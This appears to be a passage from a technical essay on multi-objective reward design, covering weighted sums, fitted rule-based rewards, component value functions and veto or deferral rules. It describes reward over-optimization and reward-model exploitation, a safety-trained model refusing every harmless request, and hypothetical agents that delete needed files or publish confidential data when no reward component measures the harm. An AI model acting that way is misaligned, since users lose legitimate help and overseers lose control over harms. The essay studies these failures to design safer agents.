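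Rita, Strub and colleagues (2024) successfully tuned a weighted sum in *Countering Reward Over-optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a language model with 7 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using a reward model that predicts human preferences. The summaries averaged more than 130 tokens, compared with about 40 for the reference summaries. The researchers then added a penalty for each token and tried different weights for it. A weight of 0.005, which subtracted half a point from the preference score for every 100 tokens, brought the average down to 50 tokens. The reference summaries lay on the Pareto front that the researchers traced by varying the weight, so a weighted sum could come close to the desired compromise in this case.

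A designer who finds it easier to rank examples than to choose weights directly can fit the weights to the rankings. Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) to teach a chat model when and how to refuse requests. They broke the desired behaviour down into simple statements about a response, such as that it contains an apology or judges the user. A second language model estimated the probability that each statement was true. The total reward was the score from an existing reward model for helpfulness plus a weighted sum of around twenty such probabilities.

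To fit the weights, they generated four responses to each prompt. For a request the model should refuse, these were an ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and a response with the forbidden content. Their written policy determined the ranking. For each pair of responses, the fitting procedure minimised

max(0, 1 + R(worse) − R(better)),

where R is the total reward. This is zero once the better response leads by at least one point. Because the total includes the helpfulness score, the fitted weights adapt to that score's scale. Fitting took a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per category were enough for a low error rate.

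| Human evaluation | No forbidden content | Harmless requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness training only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Human safety ratings added | 100.0% | 84.7% |
| Rule-based rewards added | 97.3% | 97.0% |

These results are for the whole method, including its extra training examples. To test the weights more directly, Mu and colleagues set them by hand on a smaller model, from 1 for an ideal response down to −1 for forbidden content, and also tried ten times those values. In their automated evaluation, the model trained with fitted weights avoided forbidden content in 94.5% of cases and unnecessary refusals in 93.7%. The figures were 96.2% and 90.3% with the hand-set weights, and 98.6% and 87.7% with the tenfold version. (Judging by the rest of the paper, the appendix appears to swap the headings of these two columns.) Fitting the weights therefore reduced unnecessary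 refusals but allowed more forbidden content, and the combined scores are too close to show that it was better overall. The difference in style was much clearer. The model refused in the ideal style 76.7% of the time with the fitted weights, 2.9% with the hand-set ones and 67.5% with the tenfold version.

Fitting can also reveal that no weights will work. If a designer ranks (4, 4) above both (10, 0) and (0, 10), no weights bring the fitting error to zero, and the designer learns this before training starts. One remedy is to add a component. Mu and colleagues include features that multiply several probabilities together, for example to estimate whether a response is ideal in every respect. With all weights at 1, a bonus of 5 for balance would give (4, 4) a total of 13, compared with 10 for each of the other two options.

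Rita and colleagues propose a third method that replaces the exchange rate with a target. They score a human-written response to the same prompt and train the model to match that score on each component. The reward for a component is −(r − d)², where r is the model's score and d is the human response's score. They standardise these rewards and add them with equal weights. This method can also select an option inside a dent. If the human response scores (4, 4), the option (4, 4) matches it exactly and wins.

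On the Reddit posts, this method produced summaries of 39 tokens with an average preference score of 4.23, close to the human summaries' 40 tokens and 4.14. The model with the tuned weight scored higher on preference, at 4.68, but wrote longer summaries. When another language model rated the summaries on four qualities, both methods came equally close to the human ones. Matching the targets removed the need to search for a weight, but it requires a human response for every training prompt. It also penalises the model for scoring higher than the human response. This is useful if high scores are likely to come from exploiting the reward model, but a drawback if they reflect real quality.

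### Signs that one component is paying for another

Weighted sums remain the usual choice for training language models. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026) give examples from 2025 in their survey, *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*. The developers of Kimi k1.5 combined checks of the answer with a learned reward model and added a length reward with an explicit weight. The developers of GLM-4.5V, a model that handles images as well as text, used a reward system covering many domains and found that a weak reward signal for one ability could disrupt training in the others. Shen and colleagues note that these sums need manual tuning, and that too large a weight on a secondary reward can displace the main goal.

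The total reward can hide this, so a developer needs to record each component separately. When Liu and colleagues trained on mathematics with GRPO, using rewards for correctness and length, the correctness reward began to fall after about 400 steps. They interpret the fall as a partial collapse of training. A falling component is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show by itself that the model is giving up correctness to earn the length reward.

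Individual responses give more direct evidence. Suppose a wrong answer has an advantage of −0.5 for correctness and 1 for brevity. With equal weights, the sum is 0.5, so training makes the wrong answer more likely. A developer can count how often this happens. *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a method that prevents it by standardising both rewards and combining them so that the secondary one can't reverse the sign of the main one. A response with a negative score on the main reward then can't rank above one with a positive score.

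A perfect score on one component can also be a warning. Mu and colleagues' first model trained with human safety ratings never produced forbidden content in their evaluation, so it would have looked ideal on the safety score alone, but it also refused every harmless request. Only a third of the training examples for harmless requests included a refusal marked as bad, so the reward model gave refusals almost the same score as helpful answers.

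Designers can find some bad trades before training. Mu and colleagues tested their total reward on ranked examples they had not used for fitting, and counted how often a flawed response scored higher than the ideal one. A designer can add extreme cases to such a test, such as the fast plan with 20 points of progress. That case fails at a weight of 1.5 on side effects, even though the same weight gives the right answer for the original four plans.

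## Separate value predictions with weights changed at run time

Changing the weights while an agent runs, as Byrnes proposed, requires a separate prediction for each component.

### Learning a value for each component

Temporal-difference learning corrects each prediction using the reward that follows and the next prediction. Suppose an agent takes action a in state s, receives reward rᵢ on component i, reaches state s′ and takes action a′ there. The prediction error for that component is

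δᵢ = rᵢ + γQᵢ(s′, a′) − Qᵢ(s, a),

where Qᵢ is the component value and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The algorithm multiplies the error by a small learning rate and adds the result to Qᵢ(s, a). For example, if the agent predicted 2, received 1 and now predicts 3, a discount factor of 0.9 gives an error of 1.7. With a learning rate of 0.1, the prediction rises to 2.17.

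The agent makes this correction for every component after each step. It then picks the action whose values have the highest dot product with the current weights.

All components must use the same next action a′, the one the whole agent would take. Suppose going left leads to a choice between (10, −5) and (−5, 10). If each component's prediction used the next action best for that component, both would predict 10 for going left. Even an agent using the highest-minimum rule would then go left, because the predictions are (10, 10), although either outcome includes a loss of 5 for one component.

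### SAC-D and the influence of a component

*Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) adds component values to soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm for continuous actions such as the forces in a robot's joints. SAC trains a policy to favour actions to which a learned value function, the critic, assigns high values. In the paper's version, SAC-D, the critic has one output per reward component, each trained on that component's reward. SAC-D improves the policy using the weighted sum of these outputs.

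The first version performed worse than SAC. SAC trains two critics and uses the lower estimate, because training tends to push the policy toward actions whose value a critic overestimates. Taking the lower estimate separately for each component makes the total too low. If one critic predicts 5 and 1 for two components and the other predicts 2 and 4, both totals are 6, but the lower estimates, 2 and 1, add up to 3. SAC-D therefore uses all the predictions of the critic with the lower total. MacGlashan and colleagues also added CAGrad, a method that adjusts training when the components' errors push the shared network in conflicting directions.

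With both changes, SAC-D scored slightly higher than SAC across eight simulated control tasks, though its scores varied more. Without CAGrad, it did worse than every other version on one task, a walking robot called Ant. Byrnes had expected separate outputs to make predictions more accurate, if anything, because they give the network a hint about how the reward works. The SAC-D results suggest that separate outputs need not hurt performance, but that adding them to an existing algorithm without other changes isn't enough.

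SAC-D's measure of influence is meant to show how much each component affects the agent's decisions. The basic idea is to remove a component and see how the choice changes. In the server example, the plain sum picks the fast plan. Removing task progress changes that choice, but removing obedience or side effects doesn't, even though the fast plan has a large negative score, −4, for side effects.

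Retraining the agent without each component would take a lot of compute, so MacGlashan and colleagues approximate each component's influence. They calculate the gradient of the total value with respect to the action, with and without the component, and measure the length of the difference. For a weighted sum, this difference is the component's weight times its gradient. Its length therefore depends on how sharply the component's value changes around the chosen action, so a component that is high for every action has almost no influence by this measure. The measure doesn't show whether removing the component would change the final choice.

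On a task where a two-legged robot must cross obstacles, the penalty for falling had far more influence early in training than the reward for moving forward, and the robot often stood still. MacGlashan and colleagues started the penalty's weight at 0.01 and raised it to 1 during training. Over ten runs, the robot made more progress early in training than with a constant weight of 1, though SAC-D eventually solved the task with the constant weight too.

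Component values also revealed prediction errors that a single value would have hidden. In a simulated moon landing, the predicted value of the crash penalty sometimes rose above zero, although a penalty's true value can't be positive. Forcing the prediction to stay negative didn't improve the landings. But under a unanimity rule with a threshold of zero, the uncorrected prediction would have counted as approval.

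### What happens when a component is dropped

After the programmer leaves out a component, it still affects the remaining values. These predict what happens if the agent behaves as it did when it learned them, and the dropped component shaped that behaviour. Byrnes's claim that the AI will immediately calculate values "as if that component of the reward signal had never existed" is therefore only partly true.

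Suppose an agent can go right and receive (1, 1), or go left and then choose between (10, −5) and (2, 2). An agent trained on the sum takes (10, −5) after going left, because its total is 5 rather than 4. It predicts (10, −5) for left and (1, 1) for right. If the programmer drops the first component, the agent compares −5 with 1 and goes right. The change takes effect immediately, but the agent earns 1 on the second component when it could have earned 2 by going left and choosing (2, 2).

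Switching from the sum to the minimum has the same result. Left scores −5 and right scores 1, so the agent goes right. If it did go left, it would then choose (2, 2) over (10, −5). Its prediction for left is wrong because it is based on a choice the agent would no longer make.

In this example the outdated prediction only loses some reward, but outdated predictions can also hide harm. Suppose left leads to a choice between (3, 0) and (6, −4), where the first number is task progress and the second is side effects. An agent trained on the sum takes (3, 0), so it predicts no side effects for going left. If the programmer then doubles the weight on progress, the agent will take (6, −4), which now scores 8 against 6. A programmer who checked the side-effect prediction before letting the agent go left would have seen a 0. MacGlashan and colleagues list this among the limitations of SAC-D, whose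 predictions describe one learned policy and don't show what to expect once the policy has adapted to new weights.

More training corrects the predictions, but it can take a while. *Multi-dimensional rewards for AGI interpretability and control* describes how an ordinary agent adapts to a changed reward. In the first episode it still predicts the old reward, in the next it corrects the prediction just before the reward, and the correction then moves back one step per episode. Separate values avoid this delay when the reward changes, but not when the agent's later behaviour changes. An agent that learns only from what it currently does may never correct its prediction for going left, because it no longer goes left. SAC-D learns from stored experience and recalculates the next action with the current policy, so it can correct the prediction without going left again.

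Byrnes responded to the problem of lagging habits by saying that the value check would still stop unwanted plans. In the example, a policy trained on the sum might keep proposing (10, −5) at the second step. The check would reject it under the minimum, but the agent could take (2, 2) only if its policy proposed it too. Byrnes compared the control he wanted to a car's steering wheel, which must turn the wheels instantly. Changing the weights is more reliable for braking than for steering, because it can block a bad proposal immediately but can't supply a good one.

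The objection that planning agents adapt immediately is right for an agent that plans all the way to the end. The reader who raised it pointed to experiments in which researchers change the reward at the end of a maze and observe whether a mouse has to reach it several times before changing its route. A mouse that switches at once probably has a model of the maze. Similarly, in the left-or-right example, an agent with an accurate model could look past the first move, apply the new rule to the second choice and find (2, 2). But many planning agents look only a few steps ahead and use learned values for the rest, so outdated predictions about later steps can still mislead them.

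### Keeping predictions for several policies

A designer can reduce this problem by storing component values for several policies. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues developed the method that readers recommended to Byrnes in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016). The reward is a dot product φ · w, where φ lists measurable features of each step and w lists their weights. The successor features of an action, ψ^π(s, a), are the expected discounted totals of those features if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows policy π. The action's value is ψ^π(s, a) · w. If the features are the reward components, the successor features are the component values.

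When the weights change, the agent evaluates every action under every stored policy and takes the action with the highest result:

π(s) = argmaxₐ maxᵢ ψ^πᵢ(s, a) · w.

Barreto and colleagues call this generalised policy improvement. In the left-or-right example, the designer could store a second policy trained only on the second component. This policy takes (2, 2) after going left. When the designer drops the first component, left has a value of −5 under the old policy and 2 under the second policy. The agent uses the higher value, goes left and then takes (2, 2).

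If every stored value is exact, the resulting policy is at least as good as each stored policy in every situation. It can be better than all of them because it can follow different policies in different situations. If the values are off by at most ε, the policy falls short of the best stored one by at most 2ε/(1 − γ). This guarantee depends on adding rewards over time, so it covers weighted sums but not the minimum rule.

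A second result limits how far the agent can fall short of the best possible policy for the new weights. The loss is at most

2/(1 − γ) × (φₘₐₓ × d + ε),

where φₘₐₓ is the largest size of the feature list and d is the distance between the new weights and the closest weights for which the agent has stored an optimal policy. For small changes to the weights, this is a useful promise. But suppose the only stored policy is for weights (1, 1, 1) and the designer drops the third component. The distance is then 1, and even with exact values the bound allows a loss of about 70% of the largest possible gap between a good and a bad policy. The actual loss may be much smaller, but a designer who expects to drop a component should train a policy without it in advance.

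In one experiment, an agent moved through four rooms, collecting some objects and avoiding others on the way to a goal. The value of each type of object changed every 20,000 steps, giving 250 tasks. Barreto and colleagues found that agents with successor features earned more than twice the average return of an earlier method for reusing policies, which earned about twice as much as ordinary Q-learning. The agents with successor features learned a new policy for each task, so their results did not come from changing the weights alone.

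An experiment with a simulated robot arm tested reweighting more directly. The arm had to reach one of 12 targets but trained on only four. As it learned those four, it also improved on the other eight, although it had no policy trained specifically for them.

Changing the weights doesn't help when the environment itself has changed. *Predictive maps in rats and humans for spatial navigation* compares learning agents in a changing maze. At first, when a barrier blocked the learned route, agents that predicted future locations made similar errors to ordinary agents. The predictive agents then adapted faster, for example by avoiding dead ends after a few trials.

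### Weights that follow an animal's needs

Animals regularly have to change how much each kind of reward counts. For example, food is worth more when they are hungry. *Reward Bases* (Millidge, Song and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the brain learns a separate value for each kind of reward and weights each value by the animal's current need for that reward. The weight could be proportional to the level the body needs minus its current level, so the weight for salt would be positive when the body has too little and negative when it has too much.

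They tested the model against an earlier experiment in which rats learned that one lever signalled sweet juice and another signalled very salty water, which the rats disliked. The experimenters then gave the rats drugs that mimic severe salt deprivation, a state they had never experienced. The rats immediately approached the salt lever, before they had tasted salt in the new state. Temporal-difference learning with a single value can't reproduce this, because the lever's value would stay negative until the rats tasted the salt again. With separate values, the rats already know how much salt to expect, and only the weight on salt has to change.

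Dopamine neurons provide more direct but weaker evidence. According to the standard theory, they all signal the same overall prediction error. Millidge and colleagues reanalysed recordings from a monkey that saw pictures announcing different amounts of juice or banana. In 7 of the 19 neurons, the response to value depended on the type of reward. None of 1,000 random shuffles of the reward types produced as many. Most neurons seemed to carry a mixture of the errors for different types, but a simulated network learned the correct value for each type from such mixtures. Millidge and colleagues call the support preliminary because the recordings come from a single monkey.

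The salt experiment shows that animals can change their preferences without new experience of the reward, but it doesn't test the harder case in which later choices also change. The liquid went straight into the rats' mouths after the lever appeared, so the amount of salt didn't depend on their later choices. Millidge and colleagues also accept that animals may use planning in such tasks.

In Millidge and colleagues' own simulation, an agent searched a room for whichever of three objects was currently valuable. Each time the valuable object changed, the agent adapted quickly but still needed some retraining. They attribute the retraining to imprecise values learned from limited experience. Another possible cause is that the agent had learned those values while heading for the previous object.

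Millidge and colleagues also describe a version in which need affects learning, to explain why animals learn less about food when they are full. A component with weight m learns at m² times the normal speed, so a weight of 0.5 cuts the speed to a quarter and a weight of zero stops learning. This would be a poor choice for a designer who might later restore a dropped component. SAC-D, by contrast, keeps training every component's predictions whatever its weight.

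*Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) compared a single network with a modular agent that had a separate learner for each need. The agents moved around a grid with four resources and had to keep four slowly falling internal levels close to 5. The modular agent added its four learners' values, so the weights never changed. The rewards depended on need because they measured the reduction in squared distance from 5. Raising a level from 0.5 to 1.5 earned 8 points, while raising it from 4 to 5 earned 1.

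With almost no random exploration, the modular agent did at least as well as the best single-network agents. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that each learner explores whenever another one determines the action. Each learner's predictions assume that it will choose the later actions itself, which can make the values inconsistent. MacGlashan and colleagues note that a similar earlier method doesn't converge to the best overall policy for this reason. The inconsistency may have mattered little for the modular agent, because its discount factor of 0.5 made rewards more than a few steps away almost irrelevant.

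Halfway through another test, Dulberg and colleagues fixed one internal level at 20. The modular agent kept the other three stable, but the single network lost control of them and did not clearly recover. However, the two agents had different reward formulas. The single network's reward was the reduction in the square root of the summed fourth powers of all four distances from target. With one level stuck 15 points from its target, moving another from 2 points away to 1 earns about 0.03, compared with 3 if all the other levels are on target. The reward formula may therefore explain the failure better than the lack of separate learners. The researchers left the study of weights that change at run time to future work.

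### Changing the weights of a language model

Developers can change the weights for a language model during decoding, the process of choosing each next token. One approach starts with several versions of a model, each trained on a different reward, and mixes their predictions. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024) derives how to do this when training maximises reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. If the versions have the same penalty strength and the weights add up to 1, the best model for the weighted sum of two rewards gives each response y a probability proportional to

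π₁(y)^w₁ × π₂(y)^w₂,

where π₁ and π₂ are the probabilities from the two trained versions.

Suppose a response can begin with an answer or a refusal. A version trained for helpfulness gives the answer a probability of 80%, and a version trained for safety gives it 10%. With equal weights, the mixture answers 40% of the time. Raising the weight on helpfulness to 0.75 increases this to about 62%, without any more training of either version.

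The formula is exact for whole responses, but there are too many possible responses to compare, so developers apply it one token at a time. This is an approximation, because each version's probability for the next token reflects how well that version could continue the response on its own. Two versions may both give the same opening a high probability but continue it in incompatible ways, like the two components that each predict 10 for going left.

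Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of mixing in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*. With equal weights on three objectives, their method got 12.8% more overall reward than averaging the parameters of the separately trained models. They also combined models of different sizes that were specialised through other training for safety, programming and general user preference. Mixing at decoding time lets a developer try many weights quickly, but every model has to run for each token.

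Other methods keep one language model fixed and guide it with reward models that score each possible next token. *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which each objective has its own reward model and the user supplies the weights. *UniARM* (2026) replaces the separate reward models with a single one that takes the weights as an input. The paper reports better results than existing methods without more trainable parameters or a longer running time. The reward model can guide a language model larger than itself.

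These methods make it easy to reweight existing objectives, but adding a new one is harder. *MATO* (2026) points out that having a token-level reward model for every preference requires a lot of resources when users' preferences change and new objectives appear. It instead accepts written descriptions of objectives, such as a request for concise language, and their weights. *REAR* (2026) splits the reward so that the developer can give the user's preference more weight while the model generates and selects responses. It reports better results than earlier methods on tests of preference alignment and role-play.

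## The minimum rule: acting only when every component approves

A weighted sum lets a large enough gain on one component make up for a loss on another, even when a designer can change the weights at run time. The minimum rule limits such trades. Its highest-minimum version picks the action whose lowest component value is highest. Its unanimity version rejects any action that scores below a threshold on at least one component, and a second rule then chooses among the rest.

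The highest-minimum rule therefore ranks (1, 1, 1) and (1, 50, 50) equally. A designer can break such ties by comparing the second-lowest values, and then the third-lowest if those are equal too. Economists call this leximin. It picks (1, 50, 50) and never picks a Pareto-dominated action, but it still prefers (1.1, 1.1, 1.1) to (1, 50, 50), giving up a total of almost 98 points on two components to gain a tenth of a point on the other.

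Unanimity ensures that every component meets its threshold, and the second rule chooses among the plans that pass. Suppose another plan in the server example scores (20, 0, 0). It passes at thresholds of zero, and an agent that then picks the largest sum will take it, while the highest-minimum rule still selects the minimal plan. Agents that maximise progress within limits will often end up at those limits. Because component values are predictions, a component predicted to be exactly zero may well turn out slightly negative, so it makes sense to set the threshold a little above the level the designer needs.

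### Byrnes's vetoes for pieces of a plan

Byrnes argues for vetoes in *Conservatism in neocortex-like AGIs*, starting with the example of a human assistant who sometimes feels torn about what to do. He would want the assistant, and likewise an AI, to do only what is clearly good in every respect or, better still, to stop and ask.

In this post the vetoes come from pieces of a plan, whereas under the minimum rule they come from reward components. Byrnes has in mind an AI that works like the human brain and assembles each plan from familiar pieces. For example, putting on a sock combines hand and foot movements, a model of how socks stretch, and the expectation of a warmer foot. Nobody has put on this particular sock in exactly this situation before, so the brain has no stored reward prediction for the whole plan. It must combine its predictions for the pieces, all of which are about the same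 reward.

A plan causes conflict when one piece of it has a very high prediction and another has a very negative one. Byrnes's example is the trolley problem, where the same action saves several lives and directly kills someone. He describes a continuous range of ways to combine the predictions, from the minimum through the mean to the maximum. At the minimum, a plan is attractive only if all its pieces are, and at the maximum one attractive piece is enough.

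Suppose a plan has 20 pieces, 19 with a predicted reward of 5 and one with a predicted reward of −50. The minimum is −50, the mean is 2.25 and the maximum is 5. Judged by the mean, the plan looks mildly good. An agent could make it look better by adding harmless pieces with a predicted reward of 5, which would raise the mean but leave the minimum at −50.

Byrnes explained in the comments why he chose the minimum. He was fairly hopeful that an AI could learn an immediate aversion to deceiving its operator, but the AI would also have many other motives. Ensuring that these never outweighed the aversion seemed harder to him than giving every immediate negative reaction a veto.

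The proposal requires "do nothing" to be automatically acceptable when every plan is unappealing. It also requires a threshold, which Byrnes has no method for setting. If the AI reacts to the slightest conflict, it can't do anything, and if it reacts only to severe conflict, it misses important cases. He also suggests pausing the AI when it detects a conflict. The programmers would suppress one side, look at the thought that follows, then rewind and do the same with the other side. They would then reinforce the outcome they prefer. Unlike the veto, this requires tools for reading the AI's thoughts.

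A veto from a reward component can last longer than a veto from a piece. Byrnes notes that if all pieces predict one reward, learning should bring their predictions closer together. A piece that once blocked a plan may therefore stop blocking it after the plan has earned reward a few times. Reward components measure different things, so their predictions need not converge. A plan that frees space by destroying files keeps its high value for progress and its low value for side effects, however accurate the predictions become. But a veto for every piece can respond to anything the AI has learned to dislike, while components cover only what the designer decided to score.

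Ben Smith, who later co-wrote the review of multi-objective methods, described a version for components in his comment on *Conservatism in neocortex-like AGIs*. His agent acts only if the action scores at least zero on every objective, which is the unanimity rule with every threshold at zero. He also considered a single-objective agent that avoids any possibility of a negative result. He thought this agent might never act, because some remote possibility of loss may always remain, and suggested making it averse to losses instead. The same problem arises with components if the designer tests each one's worst conceivable outcome instead of its predicted value.

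### How many good and bad actions pass

Requiring unanimity blocks some good actions because each component occasionally rejects a good one. The table assumes that each component approves a good action with probability 0.95 and a bad one with probability 0.3.

| Number of components | Good actions that pass, independent errors | Bad actions that pass, independent errors | Bad actions that pass, coinciding errors |
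|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 86% | 2.7% | 30% |
| 10 | 60% | 0.0006% | 30% |
| 20 | 36% | Almost none | 30% |

If each of 20 components independently approves 95% of good actions, the share of good actions that pass is 0.95^20, or 36%. For 95% to pass, each component would have to approve 99.74% of good actions. If each of three components approves 30% of bad actions and their errors are independent, 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7% of bad actions pass. If the three components always make the same mistakes, 30% pass, and the second and third components add no protection.

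Errors coincide when components rely on the same false belief. If the agent wrongly believes that every folder on the server has a backup, the side-effect component rates deleting folders as harmless and the obedience component rates it as permissible. Even if errors coincide for only one bad action in ten and are independent for the rest, the share of bad actions that pass doubles from 2.7% to 5.4%, and more than half of those that pass come from the tenth with shared errors.

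Requiring unanimity never lets through more bad actions than the strictest component would alone, whatever the pattern of errors. The share of good actions that pass can vary widely, depending on how much the errors overlap. If each of 20 components rejects 5% of good actions, 95% pass when they all reject the same ones, and none pass when each rejects a different 5%.

Each additional component also brings a smaller benefit. Suppose 900 of 1,000 proposed actions are good and 100 are bad, and the components' errors are independent. A single component stops 70 bad actions and 45 good ones. If three components are already in place, a fourth stops only about 2 more bad actions and 39 more good ones. Whether the fourth is worth adding depends on how much harm a bad action would do.

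These figures describe one proposal at a time, but an agent may consider many. If it has five good actions, each with an independent 36% chance of passing, at least one passes 89% of the time, so a strict rule need not stop it from acting. The same calculation applies to harmful plans. If the agent considers 100 different bad plans, each with a 2.7% chance of passing, at least one passes 94% of the time. The protection therefore weakens as the agent searches more widely, especially if the second rule favours the harmful plans among those that pass.

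Lowering the thresholds lets more good actions through, but also more bad ones. Suppose a good action has a true value of 1 on each of 20 components, and prediction errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.61. Each component then scores the action above zero about 95% of the time. Lowering every threshold from 0 to −0.7 raises the share of good actions that pass all 20 components from 36% to about 95%. But an action with a true side-effect value of −0.7 now passes that component half the time, up from one time in eight.

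A designer can set a common threshold by collecting actions that people have judged acceptable, finding each action's lowest component value, and choosing a threshold that lets the desired share pass. Those values already reflect any overlap between the components' errors, so the designer doesn't need to assume that the errors are independent. This works only if the components share a scale and a zero point. The designer can also test the threshold on a matching set of known bad actions to see how many it would admit.

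### Harms that no component measures

No rule for combining components can reject a plan for a harm that no component measures. Suppose the agent considers moving the old folders to a free public website. The plan frees a lot of space, follows the instruction and loses no files, so it scores (8, 2, 2). It has the largest sum and the highest minimum of all the plans, and it passes the unanimity test. But it also publishes the company's confidential files, and no component measures confidentiality.

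Vetoes can even make the agent more likely to choose such plans. Once the side-effect component has blocked the fast plan, the agent looks for the best remaining plan. If it ranks plans by progress, it will choose one that makes more progress by causing an unmeasured harm over a harmless one that makes less.

Smith and colleagues want to reduce this danger with a longer list of objectives, each of which limits the damage from pursuing the others. For example, an agent that pursued only human happiness might keep people in pleasant captivity, but an objective for human autonomy would count against that. But as the table shows, every added component also blocks some good actions.

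A broader component can cover harms that nobody thought to list. Low-impact methods penalise any change that isn't an explicit part of the task, for example by measuring how far the world departs from the course it would otherwise have taken. Such a score would count against publishing the files even if the designer never thought of confidentiality. But almost every useful action changes something, so the designer has to allow some change, and a serious harm that involves little change may fall within that allowance.

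### Paralysis and harmful inaction

The usual objection to vetoes is that the agent will do nothing. Smith and colleagues point out that moral choices often involve trade-offs, so some component may object to every option. They therefore looked for a rule that weighs losses more heavily than gains without stopping the agent whenever all options have a drawback.

Sometimes paralysis is only inconvenient, because the agent leaves a job undone and a person does it later. It is worse when inaction causes harm, as when a server will crash within the hour but the designer measures every option against an ordinary day.

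| Plan | Task progress | Obedience | Avoidance of side effects | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete old folders | 4 | 2 | −4 | −4 |
| Empty the recycle bins | −1 | 1 | −2 | −2 |
| Do nothing | −8 | 0 | −8 | −8 |

The highest-minimum rule picks emptying the recycle bins because that plan's lowest value is higher than the lowest value of either other plan. Every plan fails the unanimity rule with a threshold of zero. If the default is to do nothing, the agent then does nothing, which is worse than both other plans on every component.

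With a no-action baseline, emptying the bins scores (7, 1, 6) and deleting the folders scores (12, 2, 4). Both pass, and deleting the folders has the larger sum. The designer has to decide whether an emergency justifies that much damage.

One reader of *Conservatism in neocortex-like AGIs* proposed a more active default, in which the AI keeps its options open while it gathers information and talks to the people involved. The reader acknowledged that keeping options open could do more harm than doing nothing if people don't yet trust the AI. Byrnes said this lack of trust was his main concern, but he agreed that freezing forever is a bad strategy for people and would eventually be a bad one for AIs.

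The default action can also depend on the situation. A car that can't find an acceptable manoeuvre should pull over if possible, since stopping in the middle lane is dangerous. The designer has to check each default in advance, because the agent takes it when no action satisfies every component.

### One faulty component

A single faulty component can block every action. Suppose the obedience component scores every plan in the original server example 10 points too low. The ranking by sum doesn't change, but no plan passes under unanimity at zero.

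Obedience is now the lowest value for every plan, so the highest-minimum rule compares plans on obedience alone. The error on obedience therefore removes the rule's protection against side effects, and the fast plan, which destroys files that people need, ties with the careful plan for first place at −8.

One remedy is to let an action pass even if one component rejects it. With 20 components and independent errors, this raises the share of good actions that pass from 36% to 74%. With three, it raises the share of bad actions that pass from 2.7% to 21.6%. It also defeats the purpose of having different components, because often only one of them measures a given harm. The fast plan fails only on side effects, so it would pass with two approvals out of three. Allowing one rejection makes more sense when all the scores estimate the same thing. A designer can also give the veto only to a few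 components that have proved reliable.

A component that wrongly approves everything is harder to notice than one that blocks everything, because it looks like a working component that has had no reason to block anything. The fault may go unnoticed until an action the component should have blocked does harm.

### Asking a person

When no action passes, the agent can ask a person instead of doing nothing. If it proposes 200 good actions a day and asks about each one that fails, it will ask about 29 questions a day with three components and about 128 with 20, assuming the components' errors are independent. People who answer that many questions may stop reading them carefully.

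The person's mistakes matter because the minimum rule sends most bad actions to them. With three components, 97.3% of bad actions fail the rule and go to the person. If the person wrongly approves a tenth of these, 12.4% of all bad actions go ahead, compared with 2.7% if the default is to do nothing. Asking is therefore safer than doing nothing only if inaction is harmful or the person rarely makes mistakes. The agent can help by reporting which component blocked the action and by how much.

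*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) examines when a robot should ask. The robot's goal is to satisfy a person's preferences, but it has to learn them from the person's choices. It can act at once, do nothing, or defer to the person. When the person has several goals that can conflict, the robot can reject an option only if another option dominates it, which in the simplest version means that the other option is Pareto-better.

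They prove that no other option ever dominates deferring if the person chooses without error. If the person makes random errors and the robot is certain what the person wants, deferring is always dominated, because from the robot's point of view, deferring only adds the risk that the person will choose wrongly. If the person makes errors and the robot is uncertain, whether deferring is dominated depends on the case. The result for an error-free person shows that deferring is reasonable, but it doesn't make the robot defer. When no option dominates the others, the robot takes no action. Making deferral the default settles such cases.

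Benavoli and colleagues also warn against forcing a person to say which of two plans is better. Suppose one plan is better for progress and the other for side effects, and the person has no fixed way of weighing progress against side effects. They may choose one plan today and the other tomorrow. A robot that assumes they have a single, complete ranking will treat the reversal as an error, and if it is also certain about its own estimate, it will stop deferring to them. Letting the person answer "neither is better" avoids this mistake but leaves the robot without an approved action.

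### Unanimity with a status quo

Economists have studied a very similar rule for decisions with unknown probabilities. Bewley (2002), in *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, first circulated in 1986, considers a person who has a set of possible probabilities in mind. The person prefers one gamble to another only if it has the higher expected value under every probability in the set. Bewley also assumes what he calls inertia, meaning that the person keeps the status quo unless they prefer an alternative.

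Suppose someone is offered a bet that pays 10 if it rains and loses 6 if it doesn't, and they think the probability of rain is between 30% and 60%. The expected value lies between −1.2 and 3.6, so they decline. The opposite side of the bet has an expected value between −3.6 and 1.2, and they decline that too. Someone with a single probability would accept one side or the other, unless the bet was exactly fair.

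Bewley's rule is nearly the unanimity rule with doing nothing as the zero point, if each possible probability is treated as a component and the status quo as the default action. But Bewley's probabilities are competing beliefs about one payoff, while reward components measure different things.

Preferences of this kind are incomplete, meaning that for some pairs of options the person neither prefers one nor is indifferent between them. The careful and minimal plans are such a pair, because the careful plan is better on progress and obedience and the minimal plan is better on side effects. Bewley argues that incomplete preferences can be rational, because a rational person pursues the goals they have and need not have a goal that settles every choice. He presents inertia as an extra assumption that is consistent with rationality but doesn't follow from it. A designer therefore has to justify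 the default action separately, because unanimity alone doesn't justify it.

Bewley contrasts his theory with one by Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, in which a person ranks gambles by their lowest expected value across the set of probabilities. If the person has to take one side of the rain bet, under that theory they take the side that pays when it rains, because its lowest expected value is −1.2 and the other side's is −3.6. Bewley's theory doesn't determine which side they take. The two theories differ in the same way as the highest-minimum rule and unanimity.

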